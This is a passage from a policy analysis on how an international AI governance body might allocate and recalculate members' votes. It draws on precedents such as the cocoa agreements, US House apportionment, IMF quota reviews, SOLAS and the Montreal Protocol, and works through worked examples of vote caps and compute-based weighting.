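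When one member is far larger than the rest, a cap can also give small members far more votes than their share of trade would suggest. ICCO (2026) lists Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Togo and Nicaragua as the first states to apply the new agreement. If they were its only exporters, the Democratic Republic of the Congo would get about 380 votes with 2% of the group's exports, because the other two small exporters and it would share the 600 votes that Côte d'Ivoire could not hold.

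If members dispute the trade figures, the ICCO's council may choose a different statistical basis. That decision needs consensus or a two-thirds majority among both exporters and importers, so the member that benefits from the disputed figures may be able to block it.

### Seats that follow the US census

Every ten years, after the census, the United States redistributes the 435 seats in its House of Representatives among the states. The US Census Bureau's *Congressional Apportionment* records only one exception since 1790, after the 1920 census. At that time, Congress had to pass a new law for each redistribution, and members from states that stood to lose seats helped block that one. A 1929 law made the process automatic.

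The Commerce Department now counts the population and reports it to the President, who sends Congress the number of seats each state will have. Every state gets one seat. The other 385 go out one at a time, each to the state with the highest value of

population / √(*n*(*n* + 1))

where *n* is the number of seats the state already has. After the 2020 census, seven seats moved between states. New York lost one of them and would have kept it with 89 more people.

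Margins this small give people a reason to fight over who is counted. In September 2026 the Trump administration proposed to exclude undocumented and temporary immigrants from the count, according to Roll Call's *Census overhaul proposed by Trump administration could reshape Congress* (2026). The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, objects that the rule would remove millions of people, many of them in the country lawfully, although the Constitution requires a count of the "whole number of persons in each State". States have also sued. Missouri wants the government to redo even the distribution based on the 2020 census, according to The Independent's *Immigrant rights groups seek to dismiss a Republican lawsuit to exclude noncitizens*. The count also guides $2.8 trillion in federal funding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuits by Trump allies could shape how the 2030 census is done*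 (2026).

The automatic rule has therefore prevented another deadlock like that of the 1920s, but the political fight is now over the data. U.S. courts can settle such disputes, whereas an AI body might have no courts, and computing capacity is much harder to count than people.

### Reviews that still need a vote

The IMF's treaty requires a review of quotas at least every five years, but any change needs 85% of the votes. Seven of the 16 general reviews completed ended with no increase. A fixed date keeps the subject on the agenda, but a member that benefits from the existing distribution can wait for the review to fail.

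The UN Charter put a review conference on the General Assembly's agenda for 1955. The Assembly agreed to hold one "at an appropriate time" but has never done so.

A charter can make a review more effective by specifying what happens if it ends without agreement. In the example body, new votes calculated from a formula could take effect on the review date unless four of the six members agreed on something else. The members that stood to gain from the formula could then wait, while those that stood to lose would have to offer a compromise.

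### Silence as consent

Governments used to have to accept each change to the main treaty on ship safety. Between 1966 and 1973 they adopted several sets of amendments to the 1960 version, and none received enough acceptances to take effect. The 1974 version, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, introduced tacit acceptance for most of its technical rules:

1. The IMO circulates a proposed amendment at least six months before a vote.
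2. Its safety committee, enlarged to include every party to the treaty, adopts the amendment by two thirds of the parties present and voting.
3. Governments then have a period to object, normally two years and never less than one.
4. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objecting parties have at least half of the world's merchant shipping tonnage.
5. Otherwise it takes effect six months later for every party that has not objected.

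The IMO's members now regularly revise safety rules this way, while their amendment to enlarge the IMO Council, which requires active acceptance, still has far fewer acceptances than it needs. The same governments are involved in both, so the procedure probably explains much of the difference, although technical rules are also less contentious than Council seats.

Tacit acceptance would suit an AI treaty's technical limits, such as a ceiling on training runs. To use it for changes to voting rules, the charter would have to remove the individual opt-out. Members could still block a change if enough of them objected, but no member could exempt itself from a change that took effect.

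The charter must also specify whether members' objections to a recalculation are weighted by the old vote allocation or the new one. Suppose the example body allocates votes by AI capacity, and members with half the votes can stop a recalculation. If C's share of capacity has fallen from 70% to 45%, C alone can block the change under the old allocation but not under the new one.

### Adjustments that bind everyone

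The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its parties can use an "adjustment" to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the adjustment binds every party without ratification. A party must submit its proposal at least six months before the meeting. If the parties cannot reach consensus, the adjustment needs the support of two thirds of those voting, including separate majorities of developing and developed countries. It takes effect six months after the UN notifies the parties.

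The parties have used this procedure repeatedly by consensus. In 2007 they brought forward the phase-out of one group of refrigerants by about ten years. But an adjustment cannot add a new chemical, so the parties had to adopt a formal amendment in 2016 to cover another group of refrigerants. That amendment binds only the countries that ratify it.

The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure may be the best model for revising how votes are distributed. The charter could list each member's votes in an annex, and a majority in each group of members could change the annex but nothing else. In 2006 a US appeals court held that American courts could not enforce a decision by the protocol's parties on exemptions for a pesticide. That limit would matter less for a new distribution of votes, because the organisation counts the votes and doesn't need national courts to enforce the change.

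The difficulty would be choosing the groups. If the charter required a majority of the leading AI powers, and that group included only the United States and China, both countries would have to agree, so each could veto any reduction in its own votes.

### Charters that expire

Founders who can't agree on permanent rules can adopt provisional ones, as Intelsat's founders did. Trade negotiators did the same in 1947 but set no end date, and governments applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade "provisionally" for 47 years.

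An end date gives dissatisfied members bargaining power only until it is removed. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required its parties to decide after 25 years whether to extend it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. States without nuclear weapons got promises on disarmament in return, but they could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse if the nuclear powers broke those promises.

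The rule for what happens when the founding votes expire matters more than the expiry date. If those votes continue until members agree on new ones, the members they favour will delay. If the whole charter lapses, a state that wants no controls on AI need only block agreement. A safer clause would keep the body and its inspections running but replace the founding votes with a default formula, such as a base of votes for every member and a cap on the largest member's share. The leading state would then have a reason to negotiate before the deadline, and no state could end the inspections by refusing to negotiate.

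### Leaving and starting again

Members can also abandon a charter that they cannot amend. The first constitution of the United States, the Articles of Confederation, required every state's consent to an amendment. The 1787 convention instead wrote a new constitution that would take effect among the ratifying states once nine of the 13 had approved it.

The Cocoa Agreement has just gone through something similar. The 2010 agreement ran for ten years from 2012, and members extended it to September 2026. In 2022 they adopted amendments that would have made it permanent. The amendments needed acceptance by 75% of members with 85% of the votes on both the exporting and importing sides, so they couldn't pass without the EU. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the approval of amendments* (2025) came three years later, after the ICCO had moved the deadline to June 2026.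 The European Parliament consented only in April 2026, by 601 votes to 13, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *International Cocoa Agreement* (2026).

By then a UN conference had already adopted a replacement treaty. It was to take effect once exporting countries with 80% of exports and importing countries with 60% of imports had joined. Too few had joined, but a fallback clause let those that had start it among themselves, which they did from 1 October, as *Cacao : l’Accord international de 2026 entre définitivement en vigueur le 1er octobre* (2026) reports. The 2010 agreement had missed its targets too. Shortly before that agreement began, the United Nations recorded participation by countries with 43% of exports and 55% of imports.

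The new treaty is also easier to amend. An amendment passes if half of the members on each side, holding half of that side's votes, accept it. A member that does not accept it in time drops out of the treaty unless the ICCO's council extends the deadline. Under the 2025 distribution of votes, Côte d'Ivoire could no longer block an amendment alone, though the EU still could.

Starting again is riskier for an AI regulator than for a cocoa body. allAfrica's *Conférence internationale sur le cacao* (2026) reports that the exporters' spokesman, Aly Touré, said two states were enough to start the new agreement but the organisation needed more for its finances. If an AI body shrank to a few members during a transition, the countries outside could build without inspection. Starting again also favours powerful members. In the example body, A and C could found a new organisation with 85% of the computing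 capacity, but nobody would follow F out of the old one.

### How fast fixed votes would go out of date

Epoch AI estimates that the United States accounts for 72% of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 and 78% of the capacity added in the first half of 2026. If the 72% includes those months, and world capacity grew at its usual rate of 3.3-fold a year, the American share was about 67% at the end of 2025. It would then have risen about five percentage points in six months, almost as much as the shift from the IMF's 2010 package, which took five years to take effect.

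Votes fixed two or three years ago would be further out of date. At that growth rate, chips that existed two years ago make up only 9% of today's capacity, and chips that existed three years ago only 3%. The table, which ignores retired chips, shows how this could affect two imaginary countries. The first had 10% of the world's capacity when members fixed the votes but has bought only 2% of the capacity added since. The second started with none and has bought 10% of that new capacity.

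| Votes fixed | First country: votes | First country: capacity now | Second country: votes | Second country: capacity now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years ago | 10% | 2.7% | 0% | 9.1% |
| Three years ago | 10% | 2.2% | 0% | 9.7% |

### The example body after A catches up

Suppose the example body allocates votes by AI capacity, and C's share of capacity falls from 70% to 45% while A's rises from 15% to 40%. If votes were fixed at the founding, C would still decide everything alone. The table shows the recalculated votes, with and without a cap of 40%. Votes above the cap go to the other members in proportion to their capacity, except A, which is already at the cap.

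| Member | Founding votes, no cap | Founding votes, capped | New votes, no cap | New votes, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| B | 8 | 16 | 8 | 10.7 |
| C | 70 | 40 | 45 | 40 |
| D | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.7 |
| E | 4 | 8 | 4 | 5.3 |
| F | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.3 |

Recalculation alone, without the cap, ends C's control, but C can still pass a decision by simple majority with B, or with D and E. A needs more help, for instance from both B and E. C has 40% of the decisive positions on the Banzhaf index, and A and B have 21% each, although A has five times B's votes.

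With the cap, any two of A, B and C can pass a decision, and no group can pass one without two of them. B therefore becomes as powerful as A or C, with only a quarter as many votes as either. D, E and F gain votes from the cap but lose all their influence. If decisions need two thirds of the votes, A and C can pass anything together and each can block alone, so B becomes powerless too. A cap of 40% would stop one member from controlling decisions but could let two control them together. Founders who want to avoid that would need a cap below one third, or a separate majority of members.

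### Whether automatic rules reward the fastest builder

The main objection to recalculating votes from AI capacity is that it rewards whoever builds fastest with more votes. A cap removes this incentive for members well above it. C has 40 votes whether its share of capacity is 70% or 45%, just as Côte d'Ivoire had 400 votes in 2021 and 2025. But the cap strengthens the incentive for everyone else. At the founding, the other five members share 60 votes for 30% of the capacity, so each percentage point gives them two votes instead of the one it would give without a cap.

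Averaging over several years delays the reward for adding computing power and limits the effect of a temporary surge, but how much depends on whether the body averages members' *shares* or *amounts*. Suppose C's share drops from 70% to 45% in a single year and stays there. With a three-year average of shares, C has 61.7% of the votes after the first recalculation and 53.3% after the second, so it keeps its majority for two extra years. The Cocoa Agreement instead averages amounts, in its case of exports. When total computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, averaging amounts gives C 52% and then 47%. This method smooths very little because the latest year makes up 72% of the three-year total. A slower average gives members less reason to rush to build, but votes take longer to reflect changes in their shares of computing power.

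Disputes over data are harder to limit. A cap makes some of them irrelevant, since it would not matter whether the United States had 67% or 72% of capacity. Smuggled chips and rented data centres could still change the shares of China and most other countries. Independent measurement would help only if the measurers could inspect data centres and company records, which the private groups producing today's estimates can't do.

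The charter should also bar members from making the final decision on disputed figures that affect them. An expert panel could have a fixed time to rule. The previous year's votes would apply until then, and no one could reopen decisions already taken. Even with these safeguards, population would be a safer basis for automatic recalculation than capacity. Capacity could still determine a few reserved council seats, where errors would matter less.
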